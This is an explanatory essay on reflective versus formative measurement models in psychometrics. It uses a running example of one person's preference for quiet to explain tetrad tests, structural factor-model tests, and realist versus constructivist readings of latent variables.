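# Reflective and formative models of preference and value

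## What are reflective and formative models, and what does each say about a preference?

Psychometrics studies how to measure attributes that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence, extraversion or depression. Psychometricians record things they can observe, mostly test scores and answers to questionnaires, and use a statistical model to connect these to the attribute. In a reflective model the attribute causes the scores, while in a formative model the scores determine the attribute, either because they help to bring it about or because the attribute is only a summary of them. The same question of direction arises for preferences and values, which people also infer from what others do and say.

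Ruth rents a flat at the end of a dead-end lane, spends her holidays in a mountain hut and asks for the corner table in restaurants. Her friends say that she prefers quiet to company. On the reflective reading, they mean that Ruth has a settled preference in her mind, which led her to make these three choices. On a formative reading, "prefers quiet" is a score that her friends compute from the choices, much as a school computes a grade average, and no separate preference in her mind caused the choices.

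Ruth's choices are *indicators*, which are observed variables that a model ties to a *latent variable*. Researchers do not observe a latent variable and have to infer it from the variables they do observe. Bollen (2002), in *Latent Variables in Psychology and the Social Sciences*, proposes calling a variable latent when a sample contains no values of it for at least some cases. He points out that temperature was latent in this sense before accurate thermometers existed. For illustration, we can score each choice from 0 (as sociable as possible) to 10 (as quiet as possible), giving Ruth's flat 9, her holiday 8 and her table 7.

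### The reflective model

Let η (the Greek letter eta) stand for the strength of a person's preference for quiet, and let x₁, x₂ and x₃ stand for the scores of the flat, the holiday and the table. The reflective model has one equation for each indicator, all of the same form:

x_i = λ_i·η + ε_i

Here λ_i (lambda) is the *loading* of indicator i, which is how much its expected score rises when η rises by one unit. The *error term* ε_i (epsilon) covers everything else that affected this choice. Ruth may have taken the flat partly for its low rent, and the restaurant may have had only one table free. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003), in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, describe the model as an ordinary regression with a latent explanatory variable. The same idea applies to yes-or-no choices, with a curve for the probability of "yes" in place of the straight line.

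Since η is not in the data, researchers can't check such an equation on a single indicator, so they look at how the indicators vary together across many people. Suppose all the variables have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the loadings are 0.8 for the flat, 0.7 for the holiday and 0.5 for the table (these figures are invented). If the error terms are unrelated to η and to one another, the correlation between any two indicators is the product of their loadings. Flat and holiday then correlate at 0.56, flat and table at 0.40, and holiday and table at 0.35. Someone who knows only these three correlations can recover the square of the flat's loading by computing 0.56 × 0.40 / 0.35 = 0.64. *On the Nature and Direction of Relationships Between Constructs and Measures* (Edwards and Bagozzi, 2000) notes that this takes at least three indicators.

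The assumption about the error terms is a weak form of *local independence*. In its full form, local independence means that the indicators are statistically independent of one another given the value of the latent variable:

P(x₁, x₂, x₃ | η) = P(x₁ | η) · P(x₂ | η) · P(x₃ | η)

Across the population, people with quiet flats are more likely than others to take quiet holidays. But among people whose preference for quiet is exactly as strong as Ruth's, knowing whether someone has a quiet flat doesn't help predict whether they take quiet holidays, because the choices are related only through the preference.

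This strong assumption can easily be false. Quiet flats may cost so much that their tenants can afford only a camping holiday in the woods. The flat then influences the holiday whatever the tenant's tastes. Bollen explains that, under the definition by local independence, a leftover association between indicators means that the researcher has missed a latent variable and should add it. The definition excludes cases where one indicator affects another.

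### The formative model

The formative model turns the equation around:

η = Σ w_i·x_i + ζ

The symbol Σ stands for a sum over the indicators, w_i is the *weight* of indicator i, and ζ (zeta) is a remainder for whatever else determines η. With a weight of one third for each choice and no remainder, Ruth's preference for quiet is (9 + 8 + 7) / 3 = 8. A formative variable with ζ = 0 is a *composite*. Anyone who has the three scores can compute it exactly, so it is hardly latent. The components of a composite don't need to be positively correlated. Scores for quiet flats and quiet holidays could be unrelated across the population, or even negatively related, and the average of the three scores would still be well defined.

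Whether ζ is zero matters because researchers use the word "formative" for two different relations, as Bollen and Bauldry (2011) complain in *Three Cs in Measurement Models*. In one, the indicators cause a latent variable that also has other causes, so the equation includes a remainder. *Formative Constructs as Tailored Aggregates*, a recent manuscript in the philosophy of science, gives the examples of hunger, measured by the time since the last meal, and fatigue, measured by loss of sleep. For Ruth, this would mean that her taste for silence is a real state of mind, and that her choices, including years of living in a silent flat, helped produce it.

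The other relation is between a composite and its components. For example, population change is births minus deaths plus net migration. Edwards and Bagozzi argue that a cause must be distinct from its effect, and a total is not distinct from its components, so births do not cause population change in the way that a missed meal causes hunger. Similarly, if "prefers quiet" is a composite, Ruth's choices make up her preference rather than cause it.

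In a reflective model, the correlations among the indicators determine the loadings, but data on the three choices alone cannot determine the weights of a formative model. Researchers either stipulate the weights, often as equal, or choose those that best predict some outcome. Edwards and Bagozzi cite Heise's 1972 remark that, in the second case, the variable's meaning depends on the outcome as much as on the indicators. Weights that best predict Ruth's next flat will probably lean on her present flat, while weights that best predict whether she accepts a party invitation may lean on the restaurant table. Two researchers could therefore attribute different preferences for quiet to her based on the same three choices. Bollen and Bauldry accept this for composites but not for indicators that cause a latent variable. The effect of such an indicator should stay the same whichever outcome the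 researcher studies, apart from sampling error and changes of scale, and if it does not, the model is wrong.

### Dominance and socioeconomic status

Borsboom and colleagues illustrate the reflective model with dominance, a personality trait. A questionnaire might ask people whether they would like a job with power over others, whether they would make a good military leader and whether they try to control those around them. Being dominant makes people more likely to say yes to all three. The example for the formative model is socioeconomic status, a person's standing in the social hierarchy, which sociologists compute from factors such as income, education and neighbourhood. A raise in salary increases someone's status rather than resulting from it.

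The two models differ in what happens when a single indicator changes. Dominance is modelled reflectively. Suppose that a respondent comes back from a miserable week at an army camp and no longer thinks she would make a good military leader. The reasons for that change belong in the answer's error term, so her dominance and her other two answers should stay the same. If her dominance fell, all three answers would tend to fall with it. Socioeconomic status is formative, so a change in one indicator changes the status itself. Stenner, Burdick and Stone (2008), in *Formative and Reflective Models*, observe that someone who finishes four years of college gains status even if her job, income and address remain the same. A promotion would also raise her status without changing her education.

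Leaving out an indicator also has different consequences in the two models. Franke, Preacher and Rigdon (2008) note that adding or removing a reflective indicator may affect the reliability of a measure but doesn't change the nature of the attribute, whereas formative indicators define the attribute. For example, removing the military item from a dominance questionnaire makes it a slightly worse measure of dominance, while removing income from socioeconomic status produces a different variable.

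Suppose Ruth's employer offers her a free flat above a bar, and she takes it. The score of her flat drops from 9 to 2. On the composite model, her preference for quiet drops from 8 to about 5.7 when she signs the lease. On the reflective model, the free rent belongs in ε₁, her preference is as strong as before, and we can expect her to keep booking the mountain hut. Most people would probably side with the reflective model and say that Ruth puts up with the noise for the money. A defender of the composite model could reply that the scoring was crude. A better score would account for what each option cost and what else was on offer, so a free flat above a bar would count much less against her liking for quiet. The example is a problem for a badly scored composite, but perhaps not for composites in general.

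Some attributes also fit neither model neatly. Questionnaires about job satisfaction often ask about particular aspects of a job, and researchers usually treat all the answers as effects of one overall satisfaction. Edwards and Bagozzi find it plausible that each answer instead reflects satisfaction with one aspect, and that the overall attitude arises from the attitudes to the aspects. The model is then reflective for each aspect and formative for overall satisfaction. A preference for quiet could have the same structure. Ruth might have separate likings for quiet homes, quiet travel and quiet meals, each of which causes its own kind of choices, while her general preference for quiet is only their sum.

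### From Spearman to the present debate

The reflective model goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman and the beginnings of factor analysis, the statistical search for a few latent variables behind many correlated measurements. In *General Intelligence*, Spearman (1904) took any correlation beyond chance to be a sign of "something common to both series". In one experiment he tested how finely 24 children could tell apart sounds, lights and weights, and had three people grade the children's intelligence. All nine correlations between a sense and a grading were positive, with an average of 0.38, which Spearman raised to about 0.58 by correcting for measurement error and for influences such as age and practice. He left it to later work to identify the common element. He illustrated the principle with two people whose fortunes rise and fall together because both hold shares in the same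 stock. This example contains both models, since the stock is a common cause of changes in the two fortunes, as in the reflective model, and each fortune is the sum of its holdings, as in the formative model.

As factor analysis spread from intelligence to many other subjects, researchers mostly kept the assumption that their measures were effects of the variable being measured. Sociologists were the first to object. Blalock (1963) set out a technique for causal inference in which some indicators cause an unmeasured variable and others are its effects, and a year later he called them "cause indicators" and "effect indicators". In 1972 Robert Hauser complained that sociologists had been "too quick to rely on the factor-analysis model" when many of their measures were better regarded as causes. But his examples included population change and the size of the labour force, and *Formative Constructs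 as Tailored Aggregates* rightly points out that reversing the causal arrow does not help with these, because the components make up the total by definition. Hauser's argument therefore already mixed two senses of "formative", one in which the measures cause the variable and one in which they make it up.

Marketing researchers took up the idea, and the terms "reflective" and "formative" go back to a 1982 paper by Fornell and Bookstein. In 1991, Bollen and Lennox made the case for causal indicators to psychologists in *Psychological Bulletin*. Bollen and Davis (2009) recall in *Causal Indicator Models* that interest seemed to intensify in response, although the article gave little guidance on how to analyse such indicators. In 2000, Edwards and Bagozzi asked how a researcher should decide whether an attribute causes its measure or the measure causes the attribute. They applied the usual conditions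 for causation: the two must be distinct, they must vary together, the cause must come first, and rival explanations must fail.

The reflective model has nonetheless remained the default. Bollen wrote in 2002 that nearly all measurement in psychology and the other social sciences assumes it, and Rigdon, Preacher and colleagues (2011) found that many researchers still assumed it automatically.

Habit is a poor reason to extend the assumption to preferences, and Borsboom and colleagues see no reason in advance to favour either model in psychological measurement. If Ruth's choices are effects of a standing preference, an observer can discover that preference or be wrong about it. If "prefers quiet" is a composite of her choices, the observer has to construct it by deciding which choices to include and how much each should count.

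## How can data tell the two models apart?

To find out which way the arrows run, researchers have to work out what conditions each model places on the observed scores, then check whether the scores meet them. Some of these checks need only one set of scores per person, but they rule out very little. The most powerful checks need an experiment.

### Correlations and interchangeable indicators

If one latent variable causes all the indicators and no loading is zero, every pair of indicators must correlate, but the components of a composite need not. For example, *Formative and Reflective Models* uses Bollen and Lennox's index of life stress, in which job loss and a death in the family may be unrelated.

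For preferences, researchers could record how quiet a thousand people's flats, holidays and restaurant tables are. If people with quiet flats took quiet holidays no more often than anyone else, a single preference for quiet could hardly be the cause of both choices. Positive correlations would be much weaker evidence for such a preference. Kruasom (2026), in *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research*, points out that indicators can also correlate because of similar wording, a common method or the respondents' surroundings. For example, people in remote villages have quiet flats and quiet restaurants whether they like quiet or not.

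A second check is whether the indicators are interchangeable. Jarvis, MacKenzie and Podsakoff (2003), in *A Critical Review of Construct Indicators and Measurement Model Misspecification*, set out conceptual criteria for choosing between the two models. In the literature that Franke and colleagues summarise, one such criterion is that reflective indicators can replace one another. Dropping one therefore leaves the attribute the same, whereas dropping a formative indicator changes it.

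In Ruth's case, we could replace the restaurant table with the seat she books on trains, and check whether the new score ranks people as the old one did. A large change in the ranking would count against the reflective model, but a small one wouldn't support it, because the components of a composite may also correlate strongly. Income and neighbourhood often go together, for example, so swapping one for the other might hardly alter a ranking by socioeconomic status. Kruasom therefore judges interchangeability by what the indicators mean, since high correlations aren't enough to establish it.

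### Vanishing tetrads

Interchangeability can also be stated as an exact equation between correlations. Suppose that the flat, the holiday, the table and the train seat, numbered 1 to 4, have loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 on the preference for quiet (again invented), and that r₁₂ is the correlation between flat and holiday, and so on. From the first three choices, we can calculate the square of the flat's loading as r₁₂·r₁₃/r₂₃ = 0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56 = 0.81. If we use the train seat instead of the table, we get r₁₂·r₁₄/r₂₄ = 0.72 × 0.54 / 0.48 = 0.81. The two results must agree if all four choices are effects of the same preference, and setting them equal gives r₁₃·r₂₄ = r₁₄·r₂₃.

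A third product belongs to the same family. Since each correlation is a product of two loadings, each of the following contains all four loadings exactly once:

r₁₂·r₃₄ = (λ₁λ₂)(λ₃λ₄) = 0.72 × 0.42 = 0.3024

r₁₃·r₂₄ = (λ₁λ₃)(λ₂λ₄) = 0.63 × 0.48 = 0.3024

r₁₄·r₂₃ = (λ₁λ₄)(λ₂λ₃) = 0.54 × 0.56 = 0.3024

Four indicators can be split into two pairs in three ways, and each split gives a product of two correlations. A *tetrad* is the difference between two of these products, and it "vanishes" when it equals zero. Four indicators have three tetrads, but if any two are zero, so is the third. A formative model leaves the correlations among its indicators free, so it gives no reason to expect the tetrads to vanish. In *A Tetrad Test for Causal Indicators*, Bollen and Ting (2000) used vanishing tetrads to build a statistical test that distinguishes causal indicators from effect indicators, including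 in models that mix the two.

The tenants whose costly quiet flats restrict them to camping holidays show how the test could reject the reflective model. The flat's effect on the holiday might raise the correlation between the two from 0.72 to 0.80. The first product would then rise to 0.336 while the other two stayed at 0.3024, and researchers would notice the difference in a large sample.

Gamst-Klaussen, Gudex and Olsen (2018), in *Exploring the causal and effect nature of EQ-5D dimensions*, treat a highly significant result as evidence for causal indicators. The result alone does not justify that conclusion, because two latent variables can also produce it, even when every choice is an effect of a liking. If the flat and the holiday reflect one liking, the table and the train seat reflect another, and the two likings correlate at 0.5, the first product is still 0.3024 but the other two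 fall to 0.0756.

Testing specific models against each other is more informative. Gamst-Klaussen and colleagues did this with answers from 7,933 people in six countries to the EQ-5D, a health questionnaire whose five items cover pain, anxiety or depression, mobility, self-care and usual activities. If all five are effects of health-related quality of life, 15 tetrads must vanish, three for each of the five ways to pick four items. Treating pain and anxiety as causes reduces the number to nine, and treating mobility as a cause as well reduces it to three. This last model, in which only self-care and usual activities are effects, fitted best. The raw answers also suggest that symptoms come first, since 3,031 respondents reported pain or anxiety without any trouble with activities and only 94 reported the reverse.

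A similar study of preferences could test whether the flat helps to produce a taste for quiet while the table and the train seat result from that taste. But the tetrad test can only count against models in which some indicators are effects, because a model in which all the indicators are causes implies no vanishing tetrads.

### Why good fit leaves the direction open

Suppose that all the tetrads vanish and a model with one latent variable reproduces the data well. It is tempting to conclude that the latent variable exists and causes the indicators. Borsboom and colleagues give a counterexample that they owe to Wood, who in 1978 considered people tossing coins. If we treat each toss as the answer to a test question, the results agree perfectly with the Rasch model, a standard model for yes-or-no answers:

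P(yes) = e^(θ − b) / (1 + e^(θ − b))

Here θ (theta) is the person's position on the latent variable and b is the difficulty of the question. The coins fit the model because we can give everyone the same θ and set b for every coin equal to it, which makes each probability one half. Some people will still throw more heads than others by chance, and a careless researcher could rank them as if they differed in ability.

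Coin tosses are uncorrelated, so the simplest check in this section would expose them. *Formative and Reflective Models* discusses a harder case, in which the indicators plausibly correlate. In 1979 Perline, Wainer and Wright applied a Rasch analysis to nine yes-or-no facts about each of 490 people, such as whether they had finished high school, had at most two prior convictions or planned to live with a spouse or children. They found that the data fitted overall, despite serious signs that the items were unstable, and described the result as a latent ability to complete parole without violations. *Formative and Reflective Models* objects that this "ability" looks like a composite. A high school diploma may help someone stay out of trouble, but a later ability to complete parole can hardly have caused the diploma. The Rasch model describes associations, which are compatible with causation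 in either direction.

Factor analysis can even give the wrong number of latent variables. VanderWeele's lecture *The Paradoxes, Perplexities, and Power of Factor Analysis* discusses anxiety and depression, which seem to cause each other. If two such variables influence each other for long enough, a factor analysis of data from a single point in time will often find only one factor. An apparently single preference for quiet could arise in the same way. Someone who dislikes crowds spends more time in the woods and grows fond of them, and being used to the woods makes crowds harder to bear. A survey years later might find one factor where there are two preferences.

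A one-factor model can also fail when a single latent variable does cause all the answers. VanderWeele simulated 1,000 people whose six answers all depended on one latent variable, but cut off the low end of three answers and the high end of the other three. A one-factor model fitted the data badly, and a two-factor model fitted well. He suggests that this may be why optimism questionnaires seem to find a separate pessimism factor. Strongly disagreeing that "things never go my way" doesn't show how optimistic someone is. A questionnaire that mixes "I love silence" with "I can't stand parties" could likewise produce two factors from a single preference. Direct influences among the indicators can also look like the effects of a common cause, a possibility that network models address.

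### Bringing in an outside variable

The checks so far use only the indicators. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt (2020), in *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation*, add a variable from outside the questionnaire. They distinguish a *basic* factor model, which only describes how the indicators vary together, from a *structural* one, which adds the assumptions that outside causes affect the indicators only through the latent variable and that the indicators themselves have no effects on anything later. Researchers usually confirm the basic model and then proceed as if they had confirmed the structural one.

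The structural model has a testable consequence. Let Z be any outside variable, for example whether someone declined the last office party (1 for yes, 0 for no). If Z is independent of the choices once we know the preference η, the average score of choice i in each group is λ_i times the group's average preference, plus a constant. The constant drops out when we compare the groups:

E(x_i | Z = 1) − E(x_i | Z = 0) = λ_i · [E(η | Z = 1) − E(η | Z = 0)]

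The bracket on the right is the same for every choice, so the gaps between the groups must be proportional to the loadings. Suppose that people who declined the party score 0.45 standard deviations higher on the flat. The flat has a loading of 0.9, so their preference for quiet must be 0.5 standard deviations stronger on average, and the gaps should be 0.40 for the holiday, 0.35 for the table and 0.30 for the train seat. If the table shows no gap at all, the structural model is false, however well the basic model fits. The proportions must hold whether Z causes the preference, results from it, or is related to it through a third factor.

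VanderWeele and Vansteelandt applied the test to the Satisfaction with Life Scale, a widely used questionnaire of five statements that people rate from 1 to 7. One factor explains much of the variation in the answers. In data from the Health and Retirement Study, the third of participants with the highest scores were 26 per cent less likely to die within four years than the lowest third, after adjustment for many other differences. For four of the individual statements, the corresponding reduction was between 15 and 28 per cent, but for the fifth, "If I could live my life over, I would change almost nothing", it was only 2 per cent, with a confidence interval from a 17 per cent reduction to a 16 per cent increase.

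A weak loading could explain a weak association, and the formal test accounts for this. With death as Z and 12,135 respondents, the test statistic was 57.25 on 4 degrees of freedom. A value this large would occur by chance about once in 100 billion samples if the structural model were true. This version of the test has to estimate the loadings and assumes that the error terms are independent of one another. A second version does neither, but it needs an outside variable with at least three groups. It checks whether the gaps between groups keep the same proportions across the items in every comparison. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt divided 10,362 respondents into four groups by survival and earlier exercise, and again rejected the structural model very clearly.

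They therefore reject the claim that a single "life satisfaction" causes the five answers and accounts for their relation to mortality. They do not conclude that the scale is bad or that a formative model is right. The scale may still be a reasonable summary of several things that matter to people, and leaving out the fifth statement might fix the problem for mortality but not for other outcomes.

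For preferences, the test may reject the structural model too easily. Let Z be an offer like the free flat above the bar. The offer changes where Ruth lives but not her holidays, so the gaps are out of proportion and the structural model fails, even if one steady preference contributes to all her choices. Prices and opportunities nearly always affect choices directly like this. They can also change the factor structure. If a city subsidised quiet flats together with trips to the mountains, these two choices would become more closely related even if nobody's tastes changed.

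VanderWeele and Vansteelandt's result also holds within groups of people who share the same background characteristics, so researchers could partly address this problem by comparing people who have the same income and face the same rents and travel costs. A rejection would then be harder to attribute to the budget, though researchers would still have to ask whether Z affects one of the choices for some other reason.

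### Changing one choice at a time

The most direct way to find the direction of causation is to change one variable and see whether the other changes. *Formative and Reflective Models* calls for such experimental evidence because a typical Rasch analysis involves no manipulation. Under the reflective model, directly changing one choice should not change the others.

Suppose a housing association raffles off flats of equal size and rent, half on a quiet courtyard and half on a noisy street, and researchers track the tenants' holidays for several years. Because the flats were assigned by raffle, the two groups should start with the same average preference for quiet. If the courtyard tenants later book quieter holidays than the street tenants, the flat has influenced their choice of holiday, either directly or by giving them a taste for quiet. A model that treats the flat only as an effect of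 the preference would then be wrong.

If the tenants on the noisy street booked the quieter holidays, the result would be harder to interpret. They might have the same preference as before but want to recover from the noise. The simple reflective equation does not allow for such compensation, because it treats each choice as a separate response to η. The tenants could therefore have a stable preference even if the equation failed.

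If the holidays did not differ, that result would fit the reflective model but would not rule out a composite, because one component of a composite can also change without the others. To separate the two models, researchers would have to act on the supposed preference itself. They could randomly assign people to a meditation course expected to make them fonder of silence. Under the reflective model, all four choices should become quieter, in the proportions 0.9 to 0.8 to 0.7 to 0.6. Under the composite model, there is no separate preference for the course to act on, so it can only change the choices themselves, and the model gives no reason to expect these proportions.

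A prediction could fail because of something in the course, such as a brochure for mountain huts, rather than because the model is wrong. A single success could be luck. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt accept that if the proportions held across many treatments and outcomes, this would be evidence for the structural model, though not proof.

Most of these studies compare different people, which limits what they can establish about Ruth. Borsboom and colleagues stress that a model can fit a population without fitting most of its members. People who prefer quiet more than others may make quieter choices, while Ruth's own choices vary from month to month for different reasons. They contrast this with height, where a person in platform shoes can reach the same shelf as someone naturally that tall, so a difference in height has the same effect within a person as between people. Nobody has shown this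 for most psychological variables. To claim that a preference causes Ruth's choices, researchers would need to observe or change her choices repeatedly.

### When one variable is too few

The tests compare models with one latent variable or one composite, and both kinds may be wrong. VanderWeele (2020), in *Constructed measures and causal inference*, argues that several things with causal effects almost always underlie a psychological or social measure. If so, it is wrong to replace them with one number, as in the reflective model, or to treat a score made from the indicators as the reality that produced the indicators, as in the formative model.

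His main example is social integration, a standard case for the formative model. A study of 76,362 American nurses added up their scores for religious attendance, community groups, close friends and marriage. Over 22 years, the most integrated quarter had a rate of coronary heart disease about 21 per cent lower than the least integrated quarter. But when the four indicators were analysed separately, the rate was about 18 per cent lower among women who attended religious services more than once a week, while the associations for the other three indicators were close to zero. These figures could still reflect unmeasured differences between the women, but they fit badly with the idea that the indicators affect health only through their sum.

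VanderWeele proposes that researchers first define what they want to measure, derive the items from that definition, and then examine the items separately as well as together. He also interprets the total score without assuming a single latent variable. If people who score 8 have different outcomes from people who score 7, we can imagine an experiment that puts one group into states drawn at random from people who score 8, and another group into states drawn at random from people who score 7. The difference in outcomes has a causal meaning if nothing else explains it, but it doesn't show which part of those states was responsible.

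Two rejected measures are not enough to show that psychological variables are almost always multiple, and social integration was never likely to be a single cause. But the argument is plausible for Ruth. Her choices could come from sensitivity to noise, unease among strangers and love of the mountains, each with its own effect on which flat, holiday and table she chooses. This would refute the model with one preference for quiet, but it would not reverse the direction of causation, since all three would still cause her choices. VanderWeele also holds that the underlying reality gives rise to the indicators. With three causes, asking about noise and strangers separately would be a better way to find out whether Ruth would enjoy a crowded piano recital than relying on her average of 8.

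## Does a latent variable have to be real?

Ruth's friends calculated her average of 8 from three choices. A psychologist who fits a reflective model also calculates a number from those choices, using different weights, and reports it as an estimate of her preference for quiet. Borsboom and colleagues ask what such a number is supposed to estimate, and conclude that the reflective model is hard to justify unless the latent variable exists whether or not anyone measures it.

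### The symbol, the score and the attribute

Researchers use the term "latent variable" for two different things. The *formal* latent variable is the symbol η in the equations, which by itself implies nothing about any person. The *operational* latent variable is the score that researchers compute from the data, usually as a weighted sum, so it is not hidden. When researchers say that an IQ score estimates a latent variable, they mean that it estimates someone's intelligence rather than the symbol η. To connect the score with the symbol, they therefore need an *ontological* view of what the symbol stands for in the world.

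This view does not come from the data. A model with five continuous factors can imply exactly the same means, variances and correlations as a model that sorts people into six types. Those statistics therefore cannot determine whether the "Big Five" personality traits reflect five continuous dimensions or six types of people.

Borsboom and colleagues compare three views. According to *entity realism*, the latent variable exists independently of being measured. According to *constructivism*, the human mind constructs the latent variable, which need not exist apart from measurement. *Operationalism* is the strictest kind of constructivism, according to which there is nothing beyond the score.

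Operationalism has the awkward consequence that it makes no sense to say Ruth's choices of flat, holiday and table all reflect a single preference. If different procedures define different concepts, a score based on the flat and holiday measures one preference, and a score based on the holiday and table measures another. Operationalism also rules out comparing two people by scoring them on different choices, yet adaptive tests, which pick each question based on earlier answers, put people who answered different questions on one scale.

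An operationalist could reply by defining the preference as an average over a large, fixed list of choices and treating any three of them as a sample. We could then compare two people who were given different samples. I think this is a good repair, but it gives up the original view, because the preference is no longer defined by a test that anyone has given.

Instrumentalists regard the latent variable as a tool for prediction or for compressing data. Borsboom and colleagues ask why they should then take their weights from a latent variable model, since no set of weights is better justified than another if there is nothing to estimate. But an instrumentalist can justify using whichever weights predict best in new data. Each prediction may then need its own weights, which is also a problem for formative models, as discussed below.

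### Being wrong about a preference

The argument from error is harder to answer. Ruth's brother Tom lives on a fairly busy street (5), takes holidays as quiet as hers (8) and eats only in silent corners (10). His average is about 7.7, so her friends conclude that Ruth prefers quiet slightly more than he does. Latent variable theory allows that they could be mistaken, and gives the probability of such a mistake for any two true positions. But people can be wrong only if there is a fact to be wrong about. Similarly, estimating a quantity assumes that it has a true value. Borsboom and colleagues think Bayesian statistics makes this assumption even clearer, because a prior distribution spreads a total probability of one over the possible values, which expresses certainty that the true value is among them.

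A constructivist can accept all this and still deny that it implies a hidden cause. A city's average rent has a true value, and a survey can get it wrong, but the average doesn't cause any tenant's rent. Kruasom points out that a composite's components may be unreliable even when the formula that combines them is exact. Ruth's friends, for example, might have misremembered her holiday or picked three untypical choices. The argument from error therefore shows that there is a fact to get right, but that fact could be an average rather than a hidden cause.

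Constructivists can also adopt the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's proposal that science should aim at *empirical adequacy* rather than truth. A latent variable model is empirically adequate if it would fit the answers of the whole population perfectly. Borsboom and colleagues object by comparing two models that predict the same data, one with a single latent variable and one with two correlated ones. To estimate the correlation, a researcher assumes that the two-variable model is true. If "true" only means "empirically adequate", this is the same as assuming the one-variable model, so the researcher would be estimating a correlation between two variables while assuming that there is only one.

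This problem is less serious than it sounds, because the constructivist can treat the correlation as a number that belongs to one way of describing the data. Similarly, a surveyor can give a village's coordinates on one map grid even though another grid has no such numbers. Borsboom and colleagues claim to have shown only that realism is the natural reading of these procedures, and they leave it to constructivists to work out another.

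### From realism to the reflective model

If dominance exists before anyone fills in a questionnaire and leads people to answer as they do, the arrows should run from dominance to the answers. A researcher should then regress the answers on dominance, which gives the reflective model. Researchers can treat socioeconomic status as one variable simply because it predicts health, without supposing that it exists apart from income, education and neighbourhood. Constructivist and instrumentalist readings therefore suit the formative model better. *The Puzzling Unidimensionality of DSM-5 Substance Use Disorder Diagnoses* calls formative models "measurement by fiat" because an analyst or some other authority decides which criteria make up the variable, as with professional accreditation.

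A realist about a latent variable doesn't have to use a reflective model. Hunger is real, and the time since the last meal is one of its causes, so a realist can accept a formative equation for it. Borsboom and colleagues say that a realist would naturally trace formative indicators back to underlying common causes, but a missed meal is not usually a sign of something else that also causes the hunger. A researcher can also fit a reflective equation just to describe correlations, as in VanderWeele and Vansteelandt's "basic factor model", without believing that the latent variable causes the indicators. In *What Kind of Thing Is Your Construct*, Brauer, Day and Graham add the option of a "measurement fiction", a label for correlated phenomena with no unified cause. They think that socioeconomic status and social capital could each be reflective, formative or fictional.

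So I would narrow the original conclusion. Anyone who uses a reflective model to *explain* Ruth's choices is committed to the claim that she has a real preference, but they could use the same equations to summarise or predict her choices without that commitment.

### Differences between people and causes within a person

Even if the latent variable is real, it may not operate within Ruth herself. If 70 per cent of people with her strength of preference take the corner table, each of them might take it on 70 per cent of evenings, or 70 per cent of them might always take it and the rest never. A survey of one evening per person would give the same figure in both cases.

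To apply a population model to individuals, researchers must also assume *local homogeneity*, which means that the model has the same form within each person as between people. Borsboom and colleagues cite a 1993 proof by Ellis and Van den Wollenberg that this does not follow from the rest of the model. Strictly speaking, nobody can test it either, because that would require asking someone the same question many times and wiping their memory in between. Molenaar and colleagues simulated people whose minds had different structures, with one factor in one person, two in another and so on. A model with only one or two factors still fitted the data from a single occasion extremely well.

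Borsboom and colleagues also doubt that a stable trait can cause one person's answers, because causes vary with their effects and the standard model treats a person's position on the trait as constant. They think that saying Einstein would have done worse on an IQ test had he been less intelligent only compares him with somebody else. They imagine him completing the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. He tries some rules, remembers Fibonacci and writes 13. Working memory and insight appear in this story, but intelligence does not. One could tell a similar story about Ruth's flat, in which she remembers her last neighbour's drum kit, looks at a map and signs the lease.

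The claim that a constant cannot be a cause seems too strong. If nobody has ever touched a thermostat, a log of the heating will show no correlation with the setting, yet the setting controls the temperature. We know this because we know what would happen if someone changed the setting. The better objection is that psychologists rarely know how to change a latent variable. Borsboom and colleagues allow that intelligence, under some other conception of it, might have a causal role within a person, but they argue that data on differences between people cannot establish that role, however often researchers replicate the findings.

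*Intelligence IS Cognitive Flexibility* suggests that people overlook this because theories of intelligence are usually about processes in individuals. This makes a reflective model feel natural, although the data behind it come from comparing different people.

Borsboom and colleagues sort psychological constructs into three classes according to what happens within individuals:

- A *locally homogeneous* construct has the same structure within each person as between people. They suggest mood and arousal as candidates. A preference for quiet would belong here if, in months when Ruth wanted more quiet, all her choices became quieter in the same proportions that distinguish her from more sociable people.
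- A *locally heterogeneous* construct has different structures in different people. Ruth's wish for quiet might rise and fall as one thing, while Tom, after a loud week at work, wants silence at home and company at dinner. Tom then needs two variables, even if one is enough to describe the differences across the population.
- A *locally irrelevant* construct varies between people but not within them. If Ruth's preference never changes, her choices from month to month differ only for other reasons, such as the weather or a full restaurant, and should be almost independent of one another over time.

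They expect homogeneous constructs to be rare and find it embarrassing that psychologists can't say which class intelligence or the personality traits belong to. A 1998 study by Borkenau and Ostendorf seems to count against the idea that the Big Five are locally irrelevant, which their supposed stability might suggest.

Borsboom and colleagues say that if a construct is locally irrelevant, a realist should regard it as an emergent property of the population that individuals do not have. It would be odd for a preference to exist only in a population. As in the thermostat example, Ruth might instead have a fixed preference that governs her choices but does not show up in how they vary. Tracking her for a year would not distinguish these two possibilities. Researchers would have to find something that changes her preference, or study how she makes a choice.

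### Do formative indicators measure anything?

If only the reflective model treats its latent variable as real, a formative score may not measure anything. Howell, Breivik and Wilcox (2007) warned in *Reconsidering Formative Measurement* that such scores are open to *interpretational confounding*. This term, from a 1976 paper by Burt, describes a variable whose meaning in the estimated model differs from the meaning the researcher gave it beforehand, and may differ again in the next model.

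Heise's remark about weights chosen to predict an outcome explains how this can happen in a formative model. Suppose that one researcher predicts how quiet people's next flats are and another predicts how often they decline party invitations. With invented weights that sum to one, Ruth and Tom come out as follows:

| Outcome | Weights for flat, holiday, table | Ruth (9, 8, 7) | Tom (5, 8, 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
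| Next flat | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 8.5 | 6.4 |
| Declined parties | 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | 7.5 | 8.9 |

Ruth has the stronger "preference for quiet" in one study and Tom has it in the other, although the observations are the same in both. If the three choices were uncorrelated and equally variable across the population, the two scores would correlate at only 0.46.

Bollen (2007), in *Interpretational Confounding Is Due to Misspecification, Not to Type of Indicator*, attributes interpretational confounding to a misspecified model rather than to the type of indicator. In the example, if a single taste for quiet carried all the effects of the three choices, the flat's weight relative to the table's would be the same for both outcomes. But the flat counts six times as much as the table for one outcome and a sixth as much for the other, so a model with both outcomes would fit badly. Perhaps people's present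 flats affect their next ones through habit or moving costs, without any change in taste. A researcher who added that direct effect to the model might find the same weights for both outcomes.

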